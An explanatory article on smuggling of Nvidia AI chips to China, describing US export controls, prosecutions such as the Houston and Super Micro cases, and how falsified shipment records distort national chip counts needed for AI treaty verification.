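# AI chip smuggling and its effect on later counts of national chip stocks

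## How AI chips are sold, controlled and recorded

AI chip smuggling is the movement of AI processors to countries or users that export laws bar from having them. The term nearly always refers to chips from the American company Nvidia going to China, whose access the United States has restricted since October 2022. Many chips have still reached China through shell companies, server resellers and third countries. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips smuggled by the end of 2025. The estimate has a wide margin of error in both directions, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations behind it. Sales records for smuggled chips list the wrong owner or country, so adding up those records later gives a wrong count of how much AI hardware a country holds.

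An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 and H200 belong to its Hopper generation, and the faster B200 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell. The chips are usually sold in servers of eight. Because they differ in speed, analysts add them up in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI converts by the number of 8-bit arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second. On that scale, 400 of the older A100s equal 126 H100e, and one B200 equals more than two. The unit is crude because it ignores memory. An H200 has far more memory than an H100, which matters a good deal for running large models, but it still counts as one H100e because its arithmetic speed is the same.

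### One chip and its paperwork

Nvidia designs the H100 but owns no chip factory, so TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes it. TSMC's production logs show how many wafers it used, how many working chips it made and how many it delivered to Nvidia's account. Together with Nvidia's own books, these logs are the best evidence of how many chips exist worldwide, but the logs don't show where each chip will end up.

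A contract assembler then mounts the chip on a board, and by this stage the hardware carries a serial number. Nvidia sells boards to server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus. The invoice names the server maker as buyer and lists the part number, quantity and price. The packing list or delivery note usually adds the serial numbers. Both companies keep copies. The server maker puts the board in a chassis, gives the chassis a serial number and records which boards went into which machine, mainly for warranty claims.

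The finished server goes to a distributor or straight to the company that runs a data centre, with a second invoice and delivery note. Sellers of controlled hardware commonly ask the buyer for a signed statement naming the end user (the party that will operate the chips), the site and the purpose. The seller keeps this statement on file, but it rests on the buyer's word unless somebody visits the site.

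An exporter shipping from the United States files an electronic declaration with the government, giving the consignee, the country of ultimate destination, the quantity and value, the export-control classification and any licence number. Customs in the receiving country records the importer's name, a tariff code, a quantity and a value. Neither record routinely includes serial numbers, and the tariff codes cover computers or computer parts in general, so trade statistics mix AI servers with ordinary ones. Many servers never enter the United States. A server assembled in Taiwan and sent to Malaysia, for example, generates no US export declaration, although US law still governs where it may go next.

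At the data centre, the operator records the machine's serial number and rack position in its asset register. This private register is the only record in the chain that shows where the chip actually is. If the operator later sells the server, the two companies, perhaps both outside the United States, will have an invoice, but neither Nvidia nor any government has to receive a copy. The original serial-number list still shows the first owner. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, use its existing powers to require notice of every export, reexport and ownership transfer of a controlled AI chip. The proposal suggests that in mid-2025 BIS received no routine report when a chip already abroad changed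 hands.

Invoices, export filings, customs entries, serial-number lists and delivery notes are all shipment records. Diversion means sending a chip to a user or country other than the one stated when the chip was sold or its export was licensed. It often involves a shell buyer (a company that buys in its own name for an undisclosed customer) or transshipment (routing goods through an intermediate country, which may hide their final destination). A diverter does not have to forge much, because the sale from Nvidia to the server maker and the serial number are both genuine. The end-user statement and the declared destination are false, and anyone who compiles figures from those two fields repeats the false information.

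Outsiders have to reconstruct events from whatever information becomes public. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit networks through open records, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, the equivalent of seven servers, within larger contracts between July 2025 and January 2026. The count includes only chips that a document explicitly mentions, and C4ADS thinks it is almost certainly far too low.

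### The US rules from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022, BIS barred sales to China of chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips. At the time, this mainly meant the A100. Loopholes appeared immediately.

*Loopholes Help Chinese Companies Get US Chips*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, described the main loopholes in the ban: companies had stockpiled chips after hearing rumours of it, shell companies in other countries could still buy them, and the rules did not specifically stop Chinese customers from renting the same chips through a cloud service. Nvidia also designed versions with slower chip-to-chip connections for China, the A800 and H800, which were legal to sell there.

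BIS closed that last gap in October 2023. It dropped the connection-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the export controls, and extended the licence requirement to several dozen more countries through which chips might pass. Singapore and Malaysia were not among them. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip that met the new limits.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department also imposed a licence requirement on the H20. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which Epoch AI estimates to be equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. The US government lifted the restriction in July 2025, and the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

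The largest reversal came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS, which had refused such licence applications by default, would now judge them case by case. The conditions in the BIS announcement include independent testing in the United States and a requirement that the Chinese buyer have export-compliance procedures, including screening of its own customers.

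The new policy covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that shipments from other countries and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial. A licensed H200 therefore travels from Taiwan to an American laboratory and then to China, leaving a US import entry, a test report, a licence and an export declaration. In principle, these records should make it one of the easiest AI chips in China to count.

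### What became of the H200 decision

On 24 February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chips, but none had been delivered. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

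Beijing had become the obstacle to shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips into mainland China. In August the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, though Washington had allowed them to buy up to 100,000 each. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which carries the story, adds that Chinese regulators wanted the companies to keep their H200s outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers, and had told them they could ship to Hong Kong.

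On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter ending 25 October. She gave no reason for stopping. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which reports her statement, also repeats an earlier Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to bring them in.

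Those two numbers are hard to reconcile. The H100s in Epoch AI's list of cases cost roughly $25,000 each at the server maker's price. At that price, $2.4 billion buys fewer than 100,000 chips, and 600,000 would cost about $15 billion. Earlier sales cannot explain much of the difference if exports were still minimal in mid-July. Nvidia may not yet have booked some of the chips as revenue, or the press figure may be wrong. The public evidence does not resolve the discrepancy, even though these were licensed sales, in which nobody had an obvious reason to falsify a form.

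### Why anyone would want a count

Governments may one day agree to limit AI development. Several proposals for such an agreement depend on knowing where AI chips are, because training the largest models takes thousands of chips, and chips are physical objects that an inspector can find and count. The first step would be a baseline inventory, a count of each country's chips on a given date, against which later changes could be checked.

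*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers, would give each party 120 days from entry into force to locate and inventory every covered cluster of chips and move it into declared facilities. The threshold for a covered cluster is the capacity of 16 H100s, which fill two ordinary servers. A government can find its largest data centres from their power supply, but distributors' sales records may be the only way to find a few servers in a rented room.

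*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines nuclear safeguards as a precedent for tracking AI chips. Under these safeguards, states declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and international inspectors check the declarations. Baker sketches an equivalent in which states would report the existence, location, specifications and unique identifiers of their AI chips, and inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask to see the hardware. These checks could reveal that a chip had left its declared site, but they would miss one smuggled in years earlier and never declared, because it would not be on the list inspectors sampled from. Early nuclear safeguards had the same weakness, as they concentrated on declared facilities and, according to Baker, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

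The first declaration therefore needs checking against evidence that the declaring government did not produce. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have auditors use factory output logs, customs and shipping documents, and purchase and deployment data from large users. Other proposals would create better evidence from the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chain-of-custody records, in which firms document each transfer and period of storage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would give every advanced chip a unique identity in a registry to which producers, sellers and resellers report. Either system might work well for chips made after it began, but chips from 2022 to 2025 would enter it with only their existing records.

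### Chips hosted, owned and used

"China's chips" can mean the chips inside China, the chips that Chinese companies own, or the chips that Chinese companies use. If a Singaporean company owns 10,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a developer in Beijing, the chips are China's only in the third sense, and none have been smuggled. US rules generally permit such rental, subject to end-use restrictions and checks against sanctions lists, so Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate. A count of the computing power Chinese companies use would be too low if it also left out rented chips.

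Legal ownership is less clear. AsiaOne reports that at the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga criticised BIS guidance on a possible loophole through which Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may have obtained Blackwell chips. He wanted BIS to tell the companies plainly that they could not keep the chips. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should disclose the violation themselves. Location can also be unclear for the H200s that Beijing wants kept outside the mainland. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since December 2020, while Chinese customs treats it as a separate territory. A chip in a Hong Kong warehouse is therefore recorded as in China in the US export filing, but not yet as an import in the mainland's statistics.

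For a treaty, the most natural measure is where chips are hosted, because inspectors visit buildings and a government can seize hardware on its own soil, whereas a foreign host can cut off a remote user. "Chip stock" therefore means the working AI chips located in a country on a given date, unless ownership or remote use is specified. The recorded stock is the chip stock implied by shipment and production records. The unrecorded stock is the chips in a country that those records do not show.

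Diverting chips from one country to another makes the recorded stock too high in the first and too low in the second. Suppose records put 200,000 chips in country A and 50,000 in country B, but 20,000 of A's chips have gone to B. The world total is still correct. A's recorded stock is 11% too high, which an auditor might attribute to careless bookkeeping, but B has 40% more chips than its records show. Further diverted shipments widen the gap, and it narrows as diverted chips break or are retired, which usually goes unrecorded too.

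## Shell buyers and false paperwork in US prosecutions

Most of the smuggling cases US prosecutors have brought start with an ordinary sale. A small American company buys chips or servers from a distributor or server maker and tells the seller that the end user is in the United States or in a country that needs no export licence. A freight firm then takes the goods to China, usually through a third country.

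The false end user appears in both the end-user statement and the export declaration. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), an affidavit by a BIS special agent, exporters must file a declaration for any shipment worth $2,500 or more, and for any shipment that needs a licence, regardless of value. Knowingly filing a false declaration is a federal crime. The supposed user's location determines which country's count is wrong. A chip sold to a supposed American user remains in the US count, while one sold to a supposed Thai user is added to Thailand's, even if it never passes through Thailand.

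The U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE ON MEGASPEED* (2026), dated 17 November, counts seventeen defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Megaspeed is a Singaporean company still under investigation. The statement doesn't list the defendants, but the publicly announced cases give the same total: four defendants in Houston, four in Florida, three over an order for 750 servers, three connected with the server maker Super Micro, two at a company called ALX Solutions and one at Earthmade Computer. These add up to seventeen only if one of the Houston defendants is a company, so the defendants are probably sixteen people and a firm.

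Few of the seventeen have admitted anything. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), published on 1 December, mentions guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but does not identify the cases that led to the judgments or the ruling. The accounts below are allegations except where a guilty plea is noted.

### Operation Gatekeeper

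The Houston case has the fullest public record, and a defendant has admitted its central facts. Alan Hao Hsu owned Hao Global LLC, which the local US attorney called "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources", according to Dennis (2026) in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in December 2025 that Hsu and his company had pleaded guilty on 10 October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Its announcement, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, states that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. The Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025) reported that the US attorney described it as the first conviction in an AI diversion case.

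The Wire China, a news magazine, reconstructed the purchases from court papers. Hsu initially agreed to buy over 7,000 chips from Lenovo. In the first deal, in October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards (circuit boards that each connect up to eight chips) for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was American, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November a courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, drove them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

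Lenovo told the magazine that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity and paperwork, and the court papers don't suggest that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Its sales ledger would therefore show 60 boards going to an American user. If each board held a full set of eight chips, as the price of $22,500 a chip suggests, a count based on that ledger would wrongly place 480 chips in the United States.

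For the second order, Hsu changed his story and named a Thai AI company as the end user. Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired him $1.5 million in January 2025. Two days later he paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 boards, which carried 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s and cost $55.6 million. BIS agents stopped the shipment in Atlanta in February because it had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", according to the complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop.

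The group then turned to warehouses around New York. According to the BIS investigators, workers there covered Nvidia's labels and barcodes with stickers for SANDKYAN, a company that apparently does not exist. Fox alleges that the export declarations described the goods as "adapters", "adapter modules" or "contactor controllers". The Wire China counts five shipments that workers relabelled this way. Investigators think the chips went to China through Canada.

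A false description damages trade statistics more than a false country does. Someone who searched the export database for AI servers sent to Canada would find nothing, because the entries are for electrical parts. Canada's recorded stock doesn't rise, so there is no suspicious surplus to notice. The warehouse company's paperwork would not help much either. Fox says its orders from the Chinese logistics firm typically gave the number of pallets, their weight and their dimensions. The stickers don't change the serial numbers on Lenovo's delivery notes, but somebody would have to find a board and peel off its sticker to match it with its delivery note.

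In May 2025 a tip led agents to a New Jersey warehouse, where they removed the chips. The buyers thought a thief had taken them and offered $1 million for their return, provided they could inspect the goods first. Prosecutors allege that Benlin Yuan, who runs the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, helped organise the inspectors and agreed to tell them not to say the goods were going to China. Prosecutors also allege that Fanyue Gong, the owner of a small New York technology company, directed the relabelling.

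Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, and Gong faces up to ten for conspiring to smuggle goods. Both have pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in Houston in early 2026, according to The Wire China. Hsu faced up to ten years and was due to be sentenced on 18 February 2026.

The route of Hao Global's chips is fairly clear. Fox cites shipping records showing that they reached China, some through Singapore and Malaysia, so the carriers' documents were correct even though the declarations were not. Bank transfers also helped identify the real customers, since more than $50 million of the company's money came from China. It is harder to determine how many chips an auditor should move from the US count to the Chinese one, because the $160 million covers attempted as well as completed exports. Fox puts Hsu's purchases from the supplier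 at $60 million or more, which at the prices above is about 2,600 chips, and the government seized over $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. Moving the 480 chips from the first deal is a reasonably safe correction, but the true figure might be several thousand higher.

Hsu's purchases were only part of the traffic. Fox dates the start of the wider conspiracy to November 2023, eleven months before Hsu's first order, and describes a separate batch of chips that Yuan's company stored and later shipped abroad. The Wire China found that pallets bound for the New Jersey warehouse twice came from a vendor in Massachusetts.

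Hsu's guilty plea contradicts Lenovo's invoice and the export declarations, but those documents remain unchanged, so anyone compiling a count has to know about the case and match it to the right entries by hand. The public announcement gives chip models and dollar values but not serial numbers. When KEDT's report came out in December 2025, many of the court records still could not be accessed online.

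### Janford Realtor

Janford Realtor LLC, of Tampa, Florida, was never involved in a property deal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) summarises an indictment that accuses Janford's owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, of using the company as a front to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The alleged conspiracy ran from September 2023 to November 2025. Another defendant, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama. According to Fortune (2025), the indictment describes Raymond's company as a licensed distributor of Nvidia products, so the first invoice in the chain could look normal.

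Two shipments carrying a total of 400 A100s got through between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s, which the government wants to confiscate. The indictment also lists more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

Agents arrested Ho, Li, Raymond and a fourth defendant, Jing Chen, in November 2025. All four face charges of violating the Export Control Reform Act, conspiring to violate it, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. Ho and Raymond also face money-laundering counts. At the start of December 2026, EconoTimes still described the claims about Janford as allegations.

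The false entry in this paperwork is the destination. The indictment gives the model and quantity, so the count would be simple to correct if a court accepts the government's version. The 400 A100s, or 126 H100e, would move from the American or Southeast Asian total to China's. The stopped shipments never reached China, so moving them to its total would be wrong, as would counting them in Malaysia or Thailand based on the paperwork.

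### An order for 750 servers

False paperwork can also exist without any shipment. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, acting for a company supposedly based in Thailand, ordered 750 servers from a California hardware maker for about $170 million. Six hundred of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not going to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges that English, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong intended from the start to send them there.

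English paid over $20 million in January 2024. While discussing an upcoming compliance review, he asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly into the emails. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list. In February, the chipmaker tried but could not verify the Thai end user, and the sale was never completed. In April, English tried again through another Thai company, with a new signed certificate and an order for 500 servers, but that sale was not completed either.

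Prosecutors in Georgia filed complaints against Zheng, Kelly and English on 20 March 2026. Agents arrested Zheng two days later, and Kelly and English surrendered on 25 March. All three face charges of conspiring to commit smuggling and export-control violations.

If each of the 600 controlled servers held the usual eight chips, the first order was for 4,800 chips, but no country's chip stock changed. The seller's files contain the false certificates, and an auditor working from order books could credit Thailand with hundreds of servers that never arrived. Delivery records would prevent that mistake. The value in a prosecutor's headline can reflect what the defendants wanted to buy rather than what they received. In this case, the ordinary checks worked more than two years before the arrests.

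### Two exporters near Los Angeles

The earliest of the six investigations to reach the public was a smaller one. Bloomberg Law's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025) reported in August 2025 that agents had arrested two Chinese nationals accused of using a company in El Monte, California, to send tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. The company was ALX Solutions. *2 Charged with $10s of Millions Worth of Nvidia Chips to China*, *2 Charged with $10s of Millions Worth of Nvidia Chips to China*

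According to a news report on a federal agent's affidavit, ALX bought over 200 H100s from Super Micro from August 2023 to July 2024 and declared that its customers were in Singapore and Japan. More than 20 of its shipments went to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia.

The payments to ALX came from companies in China and Hong Kong, not from the forwarders, and included $1 million from a company in China in January 2024. A freight forwarder has no use for an H100, so its name on a delivery note shows at most the chip's next stop. Here too, the bank records were a better guide to the customer than the shipment records.

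Greg Lui's company, Earthmade Computer, allegedly operated on a much larger scale. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October 2026 on a three-count indictment. The indictment accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China by using false paperwork and shipping through third countries. An FBI official quoted in the announcement alleges that he sold the technology to the Chinese government. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) dates the purchases and unlicensed exports to 2023 and 2024. Lui faces up to 20 years in prison, according to Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026).

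Dennis traces the servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and on to China, and reports $176 million in wire payments. Other shipments carried labels for Singapore. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors say exports to either country did not require a licence at the time, and the paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States. The servers did go to Malaysia, so a customs entry there could accurately record their arrival, but the declaration gave a false final destination. The count of chips in Malaysia stays too high unless somebody also records their departure.

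The indictment could eventually lead to the largest correction of the cases described here, but a dollar value is less useful for counting chips than a list of machines. At the average price in the 750-server order, about $227,000 per server, $300 million would buy some 1,300 servers, or around 10,000 chips. Cheaper or older models would change that number considerably.

### Chinese-owned buyers in California

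A Chinese-owned company can also buy restricted chips in the United States without deceiving anyone. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (25 November 2026) identified at least two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026), a summary of the investigation, names them as RiCloud AI and Aivres and reports that the US government has accused neither of wrongdoing.

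RiCloud, a data-centre company in San Jose, is one of Nvidia's "preferred partners", which gives it priority access to chips, according to Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*. Its parent is Chinese, and its chief executive graduated from a Chinese military university. A second company changed its name after its Chinese-owned parent was blacklisted, according to *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026). CBS also found that some of the chips were later leased or sold to companies in Southeast Asia.

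This appears to be lawful business. A sale to a customer in California needs no export licence, and until recently the same was generally true of exports to Malaysia or Indonesia. The Commerce Department announced on 16 November that exports to five countries, including those two, would need licences unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. It would be a crime to send the chips on to China without a licence, or to lie to the seller about who would use them. CBS's summary refers to China's "potential access" to the technology, which is a weaker claim than smuggling.

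Remote use of chips from China is easily confused with shipment to China. In an earlier investigation, the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips through Aivres to an Indonesian telecoms provider. PC Gamer, summarising the investigation, wrote that the chips had made their way to China, but lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with US export restrictions. Sending Blackwell chips to China without a licence would have broken those restrictions, so the lawyers' view makes sense only if the chips stayed outside China and Chinese customers used them remotely. In that case, the chips should be counted in Indonesia's stock.

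Faisal reports that Nvidia's public filings classify its sales to RiCloud as domestic US sales. This classification gives the first buyer's location correctly but hides its Chinese ownership. If a buyer later sells the hardware to a company in Jakarta, Nvidia's figure still counts it in the United States. An ordinary resale can therefore cause the same error in a national count as smuggling, and no prosecution will reveal the error because nobody has committed a crime. With a lease, the hardware's location is less clear, because the machines may move to the customer or stay in California while the customer connects over the internet.

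### Adding the cases up

Dennis adds four of the prosecutions together and gets about $974 million in diverted chips and servers. This total is less reliable than it looks because the four figures measure different things. The largest, $510 million, comes from the Super Micro case, in which the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that a company posed as the end user of servers that went to China. The Houston figure includes exports that failed, the Earthmade figure is an unproven claim about whole servers, and the Florida figure is money received. Adding the $170 million order for 750 servers would make the total less accurate, because those servers never shipped.

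Leaving Super Micro aside, the cases add up to about 17,000 or 18,000 H100e even on generous assumptions, counting all 7,000 of the Houston chips, 10,000 for Earthmade and a few hundred from Florida and ALX. That is under 3% of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling up to the end of 2025. Either most smuggling has escaped prosecution or the estimate is far too high, and the cases alone can't show which. Agents found the New Jersey warehouse through a tip. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, pointed out to The Wire China that the Houston group had operated inside the United States, where law enforcement is much more active than along the usual routes through Malaysia and Singapore, and wondered how many similar schemes there were.

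Corrections also come late. The Justice Department announced its case 14 months after Hsu's first purchase. The public learned of the 750-server order after 29 months, and of Earthmade's alleged exports at least 21 months after the last of them. Someone compiling an inventory in December 2026 could use court papers to correct some entries from 2023 and 2024, but would have to accept most of the 2026 paperwork as it stands.

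## Diversion through server makers and the limits of inspection

In the Houston, Florida and California cases, buyers made the false statements and supposedly deceived the suppliers. If a supplier's own staff take part, its compliance department gets false answers from colleagues as well as customers, and the people under suspicion may help arrange the inspection. Prosecutors in New York and in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, brought cases of this kind in 2026. Both cases involve Super Micro servers and an allegedly staged inspection. One defendant has pleaded guilty, but the other allegations have not been proven.

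### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three people connected to Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment charged all three with conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States.

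The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers in its own name. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

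Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment specifically alleges that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, though press reports often treat the full $2.5 billion as the amount diverted. Even if the indictment is entirely accurate, it accounts for only about a fifth of the purchases, and an auditor would have to guess where the rest went. That guess also affects Epoch AI's total, since Epoch AI lists the case among its evidence of large-scale diversion.

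Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of managing the auditors' access with Company-1's executives, arranging for a "friendly" auditor, and helping to produce false leases that showed enough data-centre space for all the servers. If prosecutors are right, the people answering the compliance team's questions knew what evidence it needed to see. In the 750-server order described earlier, similar questions ended the deal because nobody could verify the Thai buyer.

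### Dummy servers at two inspections

In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team audited the sites where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. EconoTimes reports that the team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. One auditor was away during the audit, staying with a buyer. The 2,107 figure comes from this audit, not from the US government's inspection four months later.

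If each of the 2,107 dummies stood in for a real server with eight chips, nearly 17,000 chips had left, about as many as in all the other American prosecutions combined. Dividing $510 million by 2,107 gives $242,000 a server, close to the average price in the 750-server order, so the audit may have covered roughly the April and May shipments. The match could also be a coincidence, because servers with the newer B200 cost much more than those with H100s. The Justice Department described thousands of dummies in its announcement, but an FBI official quoted there spoke of hundreds of diverted servers, so the number remains unsettled.

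The second inspection was a post-shipment verification, in which US officials visit a foreign buyer to check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto dummies, some of them left over from the August audit. EconoTimes dates a recording of the preparations to 18 December 2025, the day before the visit. Prosecutors also allege that Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer. The Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't say whether the buyer passed.

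### Pleas and responses

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). He still denied the charges in October (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and his court date is 3 May 2027, according to EconoTimes. Chang remains at large.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists the three counts from March and a new count of conspiring to obstruct justice. Sun's plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to 12 November, requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors want it. He is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

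Sun's plea is good evidence that the conspiracy existed, but it doesn't prove Liaw's part in it or show how many servers an auditor should move from one country's count to another's. Sun's testimony might help with both. The conspiracy's starting date is also unclear. China Economic Review puts it around October 2023 and Freifeld around 2024, and using the later date could leave out several months of orders.

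Super Micro is not a defendant, as the company pointed out on the day of the arrests in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). A week later its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the company was "deeply saddened and shocked" and that the three had deceived it. Nonproarchive reports that Super Micro cut ties with them, that Liaw resigned from the board, and that the independent directors opened an investigation that also covers the company's trade-compliance programme.

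Liang's account may well be right, but Super Micro's ledger and audit report would still list the wrong location for the chips, as would Lenovo's ledger in the Houston case.

### The Keelung case

On 24 August 2026 Keelung prosecutors announced charges over an order for 130 Super Micro servers containing Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) counts nine defendants, including one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counts eight, apparently because it lists an electronics executive under a related case. Police are still looking for the man who ran the Taiwanese buyer, Flying Tiger Technology.

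The main charges are breach of trust and forgery. They concern deceiving employers and falsifying documents, so the Taiwanese court could convict without deciding whether anyone broke American export law.

The written safeguards were stricter than any in the Houston case. A buyer had to be on Nvidia's whitelist, document the end user and the end use, and agree not to resell. For orders of about eight servers or more, staff from both companies had to inspect the site. Prosecutors allege that the defendants got around each of these requirements with help from people whose jobs involved the checks.

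*輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查* (葉, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, describes the participants' alleged roles. Flying Tiger got onto the whitelist in early 2025 by means that prosecutors haven't disclosed. A Super Micro sales manager explained the review process so that Flying Tiger could prepare its documents, and asked the Nvidia manager for an allocation of servers. The head of Albatron, a distributor, bought the servers on Flying Tiger's behalf and advanced the money, which kept Super Micro from checking the source of Flying Tiger's funds. A project manager at Chief Telecom, a data-centre operator, helped make it look as though the servers would run there.

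On 8 September 2025 Flying Tiger's president signed a statement that his company was the end user and that the servers would stay in Taiwan. The inspection took place two days later. Flying Tiger presented a price quotation from Chief Telecom as if it were a lease. According to 葉, the space it had actually rented plainly lacked the racks, electricity and bandwidth for 130 such servers. Some of the visitors allegedly knew this. The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) reports that the Nvidia manager and a Super Micro employee brought "unsuspecting" colleagues along, and that the Nvidia manager recorded the inspection as complete. Super Micro approved the sale.

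Prosecutors say 74 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. The authorities seized the other 56 in Taiwan. The Next Web has reported that B300 servers sell for around $1 million each in China, nearly double the American price. Focus Taiwan reports that the fugitive who ran Flying Tiger received more than $21.2 million in proceeds.

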